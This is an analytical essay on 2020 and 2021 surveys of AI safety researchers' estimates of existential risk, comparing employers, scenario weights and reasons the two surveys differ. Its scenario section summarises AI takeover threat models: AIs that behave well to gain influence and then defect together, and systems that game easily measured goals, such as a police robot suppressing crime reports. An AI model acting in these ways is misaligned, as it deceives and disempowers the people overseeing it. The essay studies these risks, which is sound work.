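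MIRI's researchers were close colleagues and were not chosen at random, so these tiny probabilities overstate the evidence, perhaps greatly. Even so, 1 in 80,730 is far smaller than the 1 in 9 for OpenAI. Among respondents who named their employer, those at MIRI clearly thought misaligned AI was more dangerous than the rest did.

### What the blank forms could hide

All these tests leave out the 17 people who named no employer, some of whom may have worked at OpenAI or recently left it. Counting recent leavers with OpenAI makes sense if the question is what sort of people the lab had hired, but not if it is what its staff thought in May 2021.

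In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) distinguishes statistical imprecision from identification problems. Imprecision comes from having few observations and shrinks as more people answer. An identification problem remains however many people answer, because the data lack something the question requires. Having only ten technical researchers causes imprecision. The blank employer fields cause an identification problem, since a survey ten times as large with the same share of blanks would leave the same doubt.

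The usual solution is to assume that data are missing at random, meaning here that people who left the employer field blank answered like colleagues who filled it in. Manski argues that this assumption is rarely credible outside a well-run experiment, and there is some reason to doubt it in this survey. The 16 people who left the field blank and gave a single figure on Q2 had a mean of 45 per cent, well above the 28 per cent for people who named an employer other than MIRI. The spreadsheet doesn't show how many of the 16 worked at MIRI. If about five did, the assumption could still be right, because five people with MIRI's average answer would account for the difference. If few or none did, people elsewhere who left the field blank were considerably more worried than those who named their employer.

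Manski's alternative is to begin with no assumption about the missing information and work out the lowest and highest results it allows. Suppose that as many people from OpenAI left the field blank as filled it in, which would add six to the group. OpenAI's six known answers add up to 124. The six lowest answers on the blank forms add up to 76 and the six highest to 487. OpenAI's mean on Q2 must then lie between these limits:

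(124 + 76) / 12 = 17 per cent

(124 + 487) / 12 = 51 per cent

The table repeats the calculation for smaller numbers of blank forms, and does the same for MIRI.

| Blank forms added to the group | OpenAI's possible Q2 mean | MIRI's possible Q2 mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 80% |
| 1 | 18–31% | 67–83% |
| 3 | 16–45% | 52–85% |
| 6 | 17–51% | 43–81% |

OpenAI's ranges are lopsided because its known answers are already low. Adding respondents whose employer is unknown could lower its mean by only a few points but could raise it by thirty. If just the person who answered 95 per cent worked at OpenAI, its mean would be 31 per cent, slightly above the 30 per cent for FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy, and the gap would disappear. Among technical researchers, closing the gap would take two people, those who answered 92 and 80 per cent. Some of these respondents may also have worked at FHI, CHAI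 or Open Philanthropy, which could move that group's mean in either direction.

MIRI's position is more secure, though not certain. If up to four respondents who left the employer field blank are added to each group, MIRI's mean stays above OpenAI's whichever respondents are chosen. With five added to each, the order could reverse, but only if the five most worried of these respondents all worked at OpenAI and the five least worried all worked at MIRI. The five least worried answered between 3 and 20 per cent, while nobody who named MIRI as their employer answered below 66 per cent.

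These are extreme cases, and some statisticians have thought such limits too wide to be worth reporting. William Cochran helped propose a similar approach to missing survey answers in 1954 but later played it down for that reason. Manski replies that researchers should accept wide limits when the data support nothing narrower. Stronger assumptions give more precise results but are harder to believe. For example, OpenAI's mean would be about 33 per cent if the six missing people were a random selection from the blank forms, but there is no particular reason to think they were.

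Non-response is another source of uncertainty. Without assumptions about the roughly 74 recipients who gave no single figure, the mean Q2 answer for all recipients could be anywhere from 15 to 78 per cent. The equivalent range for OpenAI alone cannot be calculated, because the number of eligible people there was a guess.

Forecasts made before Bensinger published the results provide some evidence of the gap that does not depend on the spreadsheet. In the comments on *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey*, one reader expected MIRI's mean on Q1 to be 40 per cent and everyone else's to be 7. Another forecast Q2 for each organisation, with MIRI at 60 per cent and no other employer above 18. Both underestimated the answers, but the survey confirmed their expectation that MIRI would be far above the rest.

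Nobody had made a comparable prediction about OpenAI. The reader who forecast each organisation separately put it third highest of six, above FHI, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy. People noticed its last place only afterwards, in a set of six answers, and one of the five employers compared had to come last. The survey does not establish that working at a lab went with lower estimates, but it also does not rule out a substantial difference.

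## The August 2020 survey of catastrophe scenarios

Answers to the 2021 probability survey do not show what respondents feared. A researcher who expected AI to cause a devastating war between states could still give a low answer to the intent question (Q2), because the weapons in that war might do exactly what their owners wanted. If staff at one employer worried more about war and staff at another more about AI systems acting against their makers' intentions, their Q2 answers would differ even if they agreed about the total danger.

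The 2020 scenario survey asked researchers which kinds of AI catastrophe they thought most likely. The best-known accounts came from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) explains that critics had since attacked those accounts and other researchers had proposed alternatives, mostly in blog posts. It was no longer clear which scenarios people in the field found most plausible.

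### The respondents

In August 2020 Clarke and colleagues sent an online survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, wanting people who had taken the time to form their own views about existential risk from AI. Seventy-five replied, or 56 per cent, compared with about 38 per cent for Bensinger's survey nine months later. Before launching the survey, Clarke's team revised the questions over about ten calls, each with a tester who filled in the survey while thinking aloud.

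The August 2020 survey's list of organisations includes four that also appear in the 2021 survey: FHI, MIRI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy. The others are AI Impacts, the Center on Long-Term Risk, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Future of Life Institute, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the academic AI institute Mila and the Partnership on AI. Some independent researchers also received the survey.

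All of these are nonprofits or academic centres, except Open Philanthropy, which is a funder. The survey can show how much people outside the labs disagreed with each other and whether their worries depended on the kind of work they did. OpenAI and DeepMind are not on the list, so there is no way to tell from the results whether lab staff feared different catastrophes from everyone else.

### Five scenarios and "other"

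Three of the scenarios involve misaligned AI. In the "Superintelligence" scenario, named after Bostrom's 2014 book, a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. It then produces a future with very little that people value. Clarke and colleagues later thought the name was probably a mistake, because the book describes many scenarios.

Two scenarios come from *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In one, developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence. Scott Alexander (2021) explains in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* that nobody might notice, because such systems have good reason to behave well. Good behaviour keeps them running and puts them in charge of more resources. If some shock then weakened human control, many systems could stop cooperating at once, and people would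 die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.

In the other scenario, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about. Alexander gives the example of a police robot that is ordered to reduce the crime rate and does so by making crimes harder to report, because that is the easiest way. As such systems take over more of the economy and government, the official figures keep improving while people gradually lose some of their influence over the future. Respondents were to count only cases that involved neither the hostile superintelligence nor the influence-seeking systems.

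In the remaining two scenarios, people do the damage deliberately. The war scenario covers a conflict between humans that would not have become an existential catastrophe without developments in AI. For example, AI might undermine nuclear deterrence, or give one country a lead so large that its rivals attack before it can use that lead. The misuse scenario covers other intentional harm, such as terrorists using AI to design a weapon or a dictatorship using it to suppress all dissent permanently.

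Respondents could put whatever these descriptions missed under "other".

### What a scenario weight means

Respondents gave the probability of each scenario, assuming that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened. Multiplying this probability, or weight, by the person's overall probability of an AI catastrophe gives their probability of that scenario. For example, someone who puts the overall risk at 10 per cent and gives the hostile superintelligence scenario a weight of 20 per cent thinks there is a 2 per cent chance of it.

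The table shows this calculation for two invented researchers who give the same weights but have different overall estimates.

| Scenario | Weight | Probability if the overall risk is 10% | Probability if the overall risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single hostile superintelligence | 20% | 2% | 10% |
| Influence-seeking AIs | 15% | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| Easily measured goals | 15% | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| War | 10% | 1% | 5% |
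| Misuse | 10% | 1% | 5% |
| Other | 30% | 3% | 15% |
| Total | 100% | 10% | 50% |

The second researcher is five times as worried as the first about every scenario, but their weights are identical. A gap like the one between MIRI and OpenAI in the 2021 survey might therefore not show up in scenario weights, which show only whether people disagree about the form a catastrophe would take.

### What people answered

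The five scenarios received similar weights, with medians between 10 and 12.5 per cent, while the median for "other" was 20 per cent. The means were higher, at 15 to 18 per cent for the five and 25 per cent for "other", because a few people gave very large weights. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 per cent or more.

Alexander was surprised that war and misuse did not rank higher. Even if the more futuristic scenarios were correct, people might use AI to destroy themselves before any of them happened.

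Most respondents thought some scenarios much less likely than others. An even spread of probability over the six options would put about 17 per cent on each, but 96 per cent of respondents gave at least one scenario 10 per cent or less, and 64 per cent did so for at least three. Half gave 5 per cent or less to at least two. Since the medians were similar, respondents must have disagreed about which scenarios were less likely.

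Rohin Shah, who had criticised the 2021 survey's headline figures, read the results the same way in his newsletter. He saw the disagreement as another reason not to take the 2021 figures too seriously.

Respondents also had little confidence in their estimates. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as about the odds of a fair die). Some of the spread may therefore come from rough guesses, and the same person might have given 8 per cent one day and 15 the next.

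The three misalignment scenarios together had a median weight of 50 per cent, which is more than the sum of their separate medians (at most 37.5 per cent). The two figures can differ because a respondent who gives one scenario a large weight and the other two small weights raises the combined figure but may leave each separate median unchanged. The typical respondent assigned about half the risk to scenarios other than misaligned systems taking control, although most discussion in this community was about such systems.

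That affects answers to Q2 in the 2021 survey, which asked about AI systems not doing what their deployers intended. If someone with a median view of the scenarios put the overall risk at 20 per cent, only about half of that would clearly belong in the answer to Q2. Someone with the same overall estimate who expected nearly every catastrophe to come from misalignment would answer close to 20 per cent.

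Sixty-nine per cent of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the hostile superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues suggest that people had come to expect some other catastrophe to happen first. Almost all the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Someone who started in 2015 with one scenario in mind and had heard of five by 2020 would probably have moved some probability to the new ones, even if they still found Bostrom's argument for the old one just as plausible.

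### How far apart the respondents were

Clarke and colleagues measured disagreement by the mean absolute deviation, the average distance between each answer and the mean. It ranged from 9 to 18 percentage points across the six options. For scale, they compared it with a hypothetical survey in which respondents split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option.

In that survey, one sixth of the respondents give any particular scenario 100 per cent and five sixths give it nothing. The mean is 100 / 6, or 16.7 per cent. The people who answered 100 are 83.3 points away from it, and the people who answered 0 are 16.7 points away:

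(1/6 × 83.3) + (5/6 × 16.7) = 13.9 + 13.9 = 27.8 points

Clarke and colleagues round this to about 28. The actual figures of 9 to 18 points are between a third and two thirds of what complete polarisation would produce.

For the hostile superintelligence, the deviation was 13 points, a little under half the benchmark. A group split evenly between answers of 4 and 30 per cent would have the same deviation. In the actual survey, a quarter of respondents gave 5 per cent or less and a quarter gave 20 per cent or more, including a few who gave much more.

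The benchmark works less well for "other" because it assumes a mean of 16.7 per cent, and the mean for "other" was 25 per cent. Under complete polarisation, with a quarter of respondents giving "other" 100 per cent and the rest giving it nothing, the deviation would have been 37.5 points. The 18-point deviation probably belongs to "other", given its higher mean. If so, respondents were also less than halfway to complete polarisation on that option.

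Respondents also showed little sign of forming two or three schools of thought. When Bensinger asked whether respondents who favoured one scenario also tended to favour another, Clarke replied that the correlations were weak. A misalignment school and a human-conflict school would have produced clear correlations, such as one between the weights people gave to war and to misuse. Clarke added that the correlations might have been stronger if the survey had not asked people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

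The skipping also affects the averages, because different people may have answered for different scenarios. If everyone had divided 100 per cent among the same six options, the means would add up to 100. Based on the published figures, their total is between 100 and 115. Skipped scenarios could explain any excess, as could respondents counting one catastrophe under two headings.

### What "other" contained

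Respondents gave the largest median weight to the option with no description. Some wrote down what they had in mind, and according to Clarke and colleagues, most of these ideas were unpublished. Samuel Martin used transcripts of all these answers to draw up a new set of scenarios in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* (2024). Martin dates the survey to 2019, a year too early.

Some of the answers Martin describes involve automated infrastructure so fragile and interconnected that a failure in one part could bring down the rest. Others describe a slow erosion of values, institutions and human abilities, or bureaucracies that AI systems run without human oversight. Still others describe a world that AI makes so stable that a very bad state of affairs lasts forever.

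Respondents may not have agreed on which scenarios counted as "other". Martin also found "other" answers about AI systems that pursue the goals people gave them and cause harm nobody foresaw, which is very close to the scenario of easily measured goals. A permanent dictatorship could fit either "misuse" or "other", depending on whether the respondent was thinking of the dictator's intentions or of a society that nobody could change. The median of 50 per cent for the three misalignment scenarios may therefore understate how much respondents worried about misalignment.

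Martin uses the medians to estimate that respondents put around 40 per cent of the weight on war, misuse and "other". But the six medians add up to only 70 to 82.5 per cent, so this figure understates the three options' share. Judging by the combined median for misalignment, the typical respondent gave them about half the total weight.

### Differences by field and employer

Clarke and colleagues published only a short version of their results, with no breakdown by employer or type of work. Alexander, who had seen the full paper, reported that respondents tended slightly to worry most about the scenarios closest to their own field. Those in government and policy gave more weight to war and misuse, while those in technical work gave more to misalignment. Alexander found the graphs hard to read but estimated the difference as roughly 10 per cent versus 15 per cent.

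That difference is large in relative terms, since one group thought a scenario 50% more likely than the other did. But it explains little of the disagreement among respondents. If the two fields had equal numbers of respondents and averages five points apart, each average would be 2.5 points from the overall mean, whereas individual answers were typically 9 to 18 points from it. Two technical researchers picked at random would probably have differed by more than the technical and policy averages did.

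The instruction to skip unfamiliar scenarios may have hidden part of the difference. Technical researchers who had never spent an hour thinking about AI and war would have left that answer blank, so those who did answer were perhaps more worried about war than their colleagues.

A difference like this could arise because researchers choose employers based on their views, or because employers influence those views. The survey cannot distinguish between the two because each researcher answered it only once.

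The difference by field may partly explain the nine-point gap in the 2021 survey between the mean Q2 answers of technical and strategy researchers at FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy. The two groups may have seen the same total danger but divided it differently among the scenarios. If technical researchers gave five points more weight to each of the three misalignment scenarios, or 15 points in all, their Q2 answers would be 4.5 points higher at an overall risk of 30 per cent. To produce the whole gap, both groups would have to put the overall risk at 60 per cent, but Alexander gives the median in the 2020 survey as about 10 per cent. Different scenario weights could therefore explain some of the gap but probably not most of it. The rest could be chance, since the comparison includes only five technical researchers.

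Much less is known about employers. Of the 75 respondents, 43 named an affiliation, and only one named MIRI. Even the full data could not show whether MIRI's researchers expected a different kind of catastrophe from everyone else, unless several more of them were among the 32 who gave no affiliation. FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy might have had enough respondents to compare, but nobody outside the project can check, because Clarke and colleagues promised respondents that only the three of them would see the raw results. Martin did later work from the written "other" answers.

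The full paper does not seem to have come out. In June 2021 Clarke and colleagues said they might publish it later and offered copies on request, and that summer Alexander described it as not public. Martin's October 2024 report still links to the short version. The closest evidence from a lab is the threat model (an account of how a catastrophe would come about) that DeepMind's alignment team later published.

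### Overlapping scenarios

A single catastrophe could fit several of the survey's descriptions. For example, a country at war might rush an AI system into command of its forces, and the system might turn out to have goals of its own and disarm both sides. This could count as war, because AI made a human conflict far worse, or as a hostile superintelligence, because the system ended up in control.

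The survey team knew about the problem of overlapping scenarios before the survey began. During the trial calls, they changed the questions to suit one tester, only for the next to ask for the earlier version back. The testers disagreed about, among other things, whether the scenarios should be mutually exclusive. Several respondents later pointed out that they were not.

In a 2023 comment on the survey results, Maxime Riché matched each scenario to the research that might prevent it. Taking the weights at face value, Riché calculated that the problem addressed by work on cooperation was about half as important as the one addressed by the hardest alignment work. Clarke doubted that the survey could support such a conclusion, because respondents had been very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and no line of research corresponded to just one scenario. Better cooperation, for example, would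 probably make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely.

Riché replied that uncertainty was a poor reason to set the results aside when nobody had better figures, and that the three misalignment scenarios did not seem to overlap much with war and misuse. The second point is somewhat persuasive, because a respondent who cannot decide whether a takeover would involve one AI system or many might assign the probability to either scenario without changing the total for misalignment. The median of 50 per cent for misalignment is therefore more reliable than the figure for any one of the three scenarios. That median would change only if respondents disagreed about cases like the war in the example above.

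### A very broad definition of catastrophe

The survey defined an existential catastrophe due to AI as one that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* noted on the discussion site LessWrong that this seems to include disasters in which AI plays no part. For example, a nuclear war that destroys civilisation in 2050, before anyone has built human-level AI, would count as a catastrophe due to AI if a well-designed system would have prevented it.

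The survey's authors replied that they had meant to include such cases and should have said so in the instructions. Their best guess was that few participants had thought of this and that it had probably not distorted the results much. But one respondent remembered being unsure whether to count these catastrophes. The authors accepted that the problem had affected at least some people.

If respondents did count disasters that AI failed to prevent, the effect would have been greatest on "other". A nuclear war in a world without advanced AI would not fit the war scenario, which required developments in AI to have been necessary for the catastrophe, nor would it fit misuse or the three misalignment scenarios. Some of the weight on "other" may therefore reflect such disasters.

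Another reader objected that the definition combined the danger of using AI too much with the danger of using it too little, although the two call for opposite remedies. The authors thought this reasonable, because in both cases humanity could have avoided the catastrophe by making different decisions about AI. They wanted only to find out what respondents thought would have gone wrong, and left remedies to other surveys. They advised readers to treat the results only as a rough guide to the scenarios people found most plausible.

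### Later classifications

*Classifying sources of AI x-risk* (Clarke, 2022) replaces the survey's list of five scenarios with a branching diagram. The diagram has a single branch for misaligned AI that seeks power, whereas the survey divided misalignment into three scenarios. It also lists stable totalitarianism and the erosion of human values separately, both of which resemble answers that Martin found under "other". Another separate entry is a "lame" future, in which people use AI to lock in mediocre values or institutions for a very long time.

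In the new scheme, a war that causes extinction or permanent collapse is a source of existential risk, while a less destructive war is a risk factor because it would leave humanity less able to deal with other dangers. Respondents in 2020 had no instructions for the second kind, so some may have given war extra weight for making a later AI takeover more likely, while others may have assigned all of that probability to the takeover. Clarke was not fully satisfied with the new scheme either, and asked readers to suggest improvements.

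Researchers still have not agreed on a list of scenarios. The Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute are reviewing published accounts of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, along with the schemes for classifying them, in *Solving the Right Problem*, a project under way in 2026. They say the field lacks a consolidated overview of these accounts, so researchers and AI safety teams may be working from different ones without having examined them. In the longer term, they aim to bring researchers closer to a consensus, and they have been asking specialists to send documents their search missed.

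## Why two surveys of overlapping groups gave different risk estimates

The 2020 scenario survey also asked for the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. The published summary leaves these answers out, but Sam Clarke gave them in an online discussion of Bensinger's results in June 2021. The mean was 23 per cent and the median 10. In the 2021 probability survey, nine months later, the intent question (Q2) had a mean of 40 per cent and a median of 30.

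The 2020 question received lower answers than Q2, but as Clarke pointed out, it should have received higher ones because it was broader. It covered every kind of AI catastrophe, including wars and deliberate misuse, while Q2 covered only those in which AI systems did not do what their deployers intended. The mismatch is probably even larger than it looks, because the typical respondent in 2020 attributed only about half the risk to misaligned AI. Halving the 2020 figures to make them more comparable with Q2 gives a mean of roughly 12 per cent and a median of 5 per cent.

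If a different questionnaire and mailing list can change the average by 17 points, something similar might explain the ten-point gap between OpenAI and the nonprofits and universities other than MIRI.

### The estimates from 2020

The 2020 survey asked for the probability under two further conditions.

| Question | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2020: AI catastrophe at any time | 23% | 10% |
| 2020: within the next 50 years | 12% | 5% |
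| 2020: at any time, with no further safety work by the community | 32% | 25% |
| 2021: intent question (Q2), at any time | 40% | 30% |

According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, individual estimates ranged from 0.1 to 100 per cent.

Fifty years from August 2020 is 2070, the date Carlsmith used in the report that started the 2021 argument. His estimate of 5 per cent was the same as the 2020 median, but it covered only catastrophes from misaligned, power-seeking AI. He was therefore, if anything, more worried about those catastrophes than the typical respondent in 2020.

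For the third question, respondents estimated the risk if AI safety and governance received no more money or work from people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or rationality, the overlapping movements to which much of the field belonged. Other people could still work on the problem. If the same respondents answered both questions, they thought on average that the community's future work would reduce the risk by nine percentage points, a little over a quarter of the total. They had chosen this work as a career, so they may have overestimated its effect.

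Even for this more dangerous world, the 2020 mean was eight points below the 2021 mean for Q2, which was about the actual world.

### How much MIRI's share explains

Clarke suggested that part of the difference came from who replied. Of the respondents who named an employer, five out of 27 in the 2021 survey worked at MIRI (19 per cent), compared with one out of 43 in the 2020 survey (2 per cent). Since MIRI's researchers gave by far the highest answers in 2021, a survey with fewer of them should have a lower average.

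The 2021 answers can show how much lower. The five MIRI respondents had a mean of 80 per cent on Q2, and the other 22 people who named an employer had a mean of 27.8. With MIRI's actual share, the mean is 37 per cent. With its 2020 share, it would be:

(1/43 × 80) + (42/43 × 27.8) = 1.9 + 27.1 = 29 per cent

The gap between this group and the 2020 mean of 23 per cent therefore shrinks from 14 points to six, so MIRI's share explains more than half of the original gap.

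The MIRI respondents explain much less of the gap in medians than of the gap in means, because a few very high answers barely change a median. Among people who named an employer, the median on Q2 is 30 per cent with MIRI and 26 per cent without it, compared with 10 per cent in 2020. If people who left the employer field blank are included, dropping the five MIRI respondents lowers the mean from 40 to 35 per cent and leaves the median at 30.

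The two surveys differed most clearly in the number of low answers. At least half of the 2020 respondents put the risk of any AI catastrophe at 10 per cent or less, but only nine of 43 people did on Q2 in 2021. If both surveys had been random samples from the same population, a difference this large would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. Random noise therefore can't have been the main cause, though Clarke and Michael Aird, a researcher who kept a database of published risk estimates, both mentioned it as a possible contributor.

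### Who else was invited

Bensinger was surprised that MIRI made so much difference, because he had expected the other differences between the two mailing lists to matter more. The lists shared only MIRI, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy, and only his included the labs.

Including OpenAI cannot explain why the 2021 answers were higher, because its six respondents gave the lowest average of any employer. Leaving them out slightly widens the gap between the surveys. With MIRI reduced to its 2020 share, the mean for the four organisations that both surveys covered is 32 per cent instead of 29.

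Bensinger thought the 2020 list had fewer AI researchers and more people at groups focused mainly on something other than advanced AI. Clarke and colleagues also wanted people with their own views about the risk, which Bensinger had not required. He guessed that his own survey reached more alignment researchers who had seldom tried to put a number on the risk. The 2020 survey might have reached more people who had spent a day working out a careful estimate but worked mainly in biosecurity or some other field.

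Before seeing the results of the 2020 survey, one participant suggested that less expert respondents would defer to what they thought experts believed. If experts shared only their more modest estimates publicly, this deference would lower the average.

The 2021 survey provides a rough test of whether a different mix of occupations could explain the gap. Ten people said they did strategy research but not technical research, and none named MIRI as their employer. Their median on Q2 was 16.5 per cent, much closer to the 2020 median of 10 per cent than to the 35 per cent for people who did only technical research. Their mean was 32 per cent, but it falls to 25 per cent without one person who answered 95.

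A survey of only people like these ten would therefore have given results fairly close to those of 2020. But the 2020 survey also included technical respondents, and its question covered more kinds of catastrophe, so its figures should still have been higher. Occupation probably explains a substantial part of the difference in medians, though ten people are too few to estimate how much.

Differences in who replied could also have contributed, since a smaller share of recipients replied in 2021. If the roughly 74 recipients of Bensinger's survey who gave no single figure for Q2 would have averaged 13 per cent, the mean for all recipients would have been 23 per cent, the same as in 2020. An average of 13 per cent is low for this field, but seven of the 22 people who named an employer other than MIRI answered 12 per cent or less. Bensinger noted that his survey was much shorter, which could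 have attracted busier people or people less interested in the subject. It is hard to tell whether such people would have given higher or lower answers.

Opinions may also have changed between August 2020 and May 2021, though the comments on the 2021 form show little sign of this. An OpenAI researcher wrote that their estimates had not moved much in about two years, and a respondent who named no employer said they had anchored one of their answers on things they had said a year or two before.

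### A menu with many low numbers

Bensinger's form had an empty box for each probability, while the 2020 survey had a menu of 33 options from 0.0001 to 100 per cent. Fourteen options were below 10 per cent and only two were above 90. Bensinger argued that such a menu leads respondents to think low answers are normal. Someone who would have written 30 per cent in an empty box might feel that answer was extreme after seeing that more than half the options were lower.

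The low options also came first. Bensinger had to scroll down three pages on his screen to reach 65 per cent, so respondents may have started from a tiny number and adjusted upwards too little. He doubted that the order mattered much.

The menu did not prevent anyone from giving a high answer, so any effect it had would have to be psychological. Rounding the 43 answers to Q2 to the nearest option on the 2020 menu changes their mean by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The respondents also didn't simply choose from the middle of the list. The middle option was 20 per cent, twice the median answer, and picking at random would have produced a mean of about 33 per cent, ten points above the actual mean.

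The menu could still have lowered people's answers. To measure by how much, a survey would have to give half of a group the menu and the other half an empty box, and neither survey did this.

### "Existential catastrophe" and "drastically less"

The 2020 survey used and defined the term "existential catastrophe", while the 2021 survey asked about a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been. Clarke considered the two nearly equivalent, but thought people could have reacted to them differently. Some of the 2020 respondents may have skipped the definition and thought only of extinction, and the 2021 wording sounds like something more likely to happen.

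A commenter who had taken part in the 2020 survey argued that questions about falling short of humanity's maximum potential warrant especially high probability estimates. The commenter reasoned that people are unlikely to arrange the future perfectly, and that small differences in how they arrange it could have enormous effects. Bensinger replied that he had avoided mentioning maximum potential for this reason. He said losing one galaxy would be enormously bad, but too small a share of everything humanity could reach to count as an existential catastrophe.

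His wording left some room for this reading, since at least one respondent was unsure whether to count a wonderful future that could have been far better. Anyone who thought only of extinction in 2020 but included such futures in 2021 would have given a higher answer the second time without changing their mind.

The broad definition that Clarke and colleagues used should have raised the 2020 estimates rather than lowered them, because respondents who counted disasters that AI failed to prevent had another reason to give a high answer. Wording is therefore a plausible explanation only if many respondents answered from a general impression of "existential catastrophe" and paid little attention to the definition.

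### A survey from a MIRI employee

Clarke agreed with Bensinger that respondents might have given higher answers because they knew Bensinger's job and opinions, or because of the forum argument that led to the survey. Aird agreed too, but would not have expected the effect to be as large as the gap between the surveys.

The forum discussion included arguments for both low and high estimates. On 3 May, the day Bensinger began sending out the survey, Paul Christiano objected to Bensinger's claim that 5 per cent was as extreme an estimate as 95. Christiano wrote in the discussion of Carlsmith's report that most events as specific as humans building an AI that permanently disempowers them never happen, so someone who predicts one needs a strong argument. He also thought the typical MIRI employee was overconfident about several steps of that argument. Five days later, Rohin Shah listed things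 he would expect to see if an AI catastrophe were likely, such as people coordinating far worse, with a nuclear war soon after 1945 and many more plane crashes. A respondent who had followed the whole exchange could have lowered their estimate.

The answers also don't suggest that people were trying hard to please Bensinger. Nineteen people's answers to the research question (Q1) tested his 2017 claim, and five of those people wrote exactly 10 per cent, which counted against it. Some of the five may not have known about the claim, but anyone who did and wanted to support it could have written 11 per cent.

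### Do people understate high estimates?

Bensinger had a different explanation for why his results were higher than most published estimates. In the discussion of Carlsmith's report, he described a pattern he thought he had seen among people in effective altruism. They privately put the chance of disaster at something like 25 or 70 per cent, worry that saying so would make them look like crackpots, and find a way to justify a figure between 1 and 10 per cent. This lets them sound moderate by saying that disaster is unlikely but still worth preventing.

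Bensinger cited a 2016 post by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy as an example of low figures in public writing. Karnofsky had given a chance of "at least 10%" that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. Bensinger argued that by giving only a lower bound, Karnofsky left readers without his actual estimate and anchored them on the lowest figure he considered reasonable.

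He later suggested further reasons for silence. Some people may fear that a high estimate would start a panic or encourage countries to race to build the technology. Others may not want the work of defending an unusual view to everyone who asks about it.

The commenter who had taken part in the 2020 survey described feeling this pressure. In two conversations with people likely to be put off by high numbers, the commenter had given unusually low probabilities for the arrival of transformative AI, and noticed only afterwards. Filling in the survey had also felt awkward, because the commenter was answering 65 per cent to questions that respected colleagues would probably answer with 10. The commenter gave the honest figure anyway. The median response was 10 per cent, as the commenter had expected.

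Carlsmith accepted that people might understate the risk to avoid sounding alarmist, but thought they might also overstate it to be on the safe side. He had tried to avoid both.

Aird objected more specifically that the theory fit earlier anonymous surveys poorly. If people hide high estimates in public, anonymous surveys should produce higher figures than signed statements. Bensinger's 2021 survey did, ranking roughly fourth highest when Aird compared it with about 15 earlier estimates. But three earlier anonymous surveys had produced lower figures than Bensinger's: the 2020 survey, one at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, and a survey of AI experts by Katja Grace and colleagues, published in 2017. Carlsmith gives a median of 5 per cent for each of the last two. Defending the theory would mean arguing that publicity lowered the signed estimates and that chance made Bensinger's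 survey the highest of the four, which Aird thought looked like an explanation invented after the fact.

The 2008 and 2017 surveys are weak evidence for his objection. The 2008 question covered only extinction caused by superintelligent AI before 2100, and the 2017 survey went to AI experts, most of whom did not work on safety. The 2020 survey is much better evidence, because it went to many of the same organisations as Bensinger's and did not ask people to defend their answers publicly. Fear of publicity can't easily explain why two private surveys of similar people had such different results. It could still have lowered the answers to both, since the commenter described feeling uneasy about a private form.

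Aird concluded that something about the 2021 survey had either attracted people with high estimates or encouraged high answers, but he was not sure what. If that was not the cause, several small effects might have added up.

### Forecasts and results

Forecasts made before the 2021 results came out show what people thought each employer's staff believed. One commenter on *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* forecast the mean answer at each organisation.

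| Employer | Q2 forecast | Q2 result | Q1 forecast | Q1 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15% | 21% | 11% | 13% |
| FHI | 11% | 27% | 7% | 19% |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 18% | 39% | 15% | 39% |
| Open Philanthropy | 8% | 35% | 6% | 16% |
| MIRI | 60% | 80% | 50% | 70% |
| DeepMind | 8% | no respondents | 6% | no respondents |

Every forecast was too low. The forecaster called the errors systematic and put them down mainly to being relatively optimistic about the risk.

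Aird forecast a mean of 14 per cent and a median of 6 per cent for Q1, but the results were 30 and 20. He had expected MIRI staff to make up about a quarter of respondents, but they made up 19 per cent of those who named an employer. He therefore underestimated the mean by more than half even though he had allowed for many pessimists from MIRI.

Another forecaster's own answer to Q1 was 20 per cent, which was also the median, but they had predicted a median of 10 per cent. They later could not remember why they had expected others to be less worried. People would make this mistake if their colleagues kept high estimates to themselves or if the survey had attracted unusually worried respondents, so we cannot use the forecasts to decide between Bensinger's explanation and Aird's.

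The sizes of the errors are more informative about employers. On Q2, the forecast for OpenAI was six points too low, while those for FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy were 16 to 27 points too low. OpenAI's staff came closest to their reputation, at least as one person saw it. They may have been as open in public as on the form, or they may have been cautious in both places while people elsewhere answered more freely when anonymous. Open Philanthropy's result, the furthest from its forecast, is the mean of only four answers.

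### What could distort the comparison between employers

Explanations that apply to everyone who took the 2021 survey cannot explain differences between employers within it. The 2020 survey's menu of answers doesn't affect that comparison, because everyone in 2021 was given the same blank box. MIRI's share of the respondents changes the overall average but not the average at OpenAI or FHI. The phrase "drastically less" may have raised answers at every organisation, but it could still distort the comparison if people at one organisation were more inclined to read it broadly.

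Each organisation's representative decided who received the survey, which could distort comparisons between organisations. FHI's representative interpreted Bensinger's description more broadly than OpenAI's did, but this seems to have made little difference to FHI's result. Three of FHI's ten respondents ticked neither research box, and leaving them out raises its mean on Q2 only from 27 to 28 per cent.

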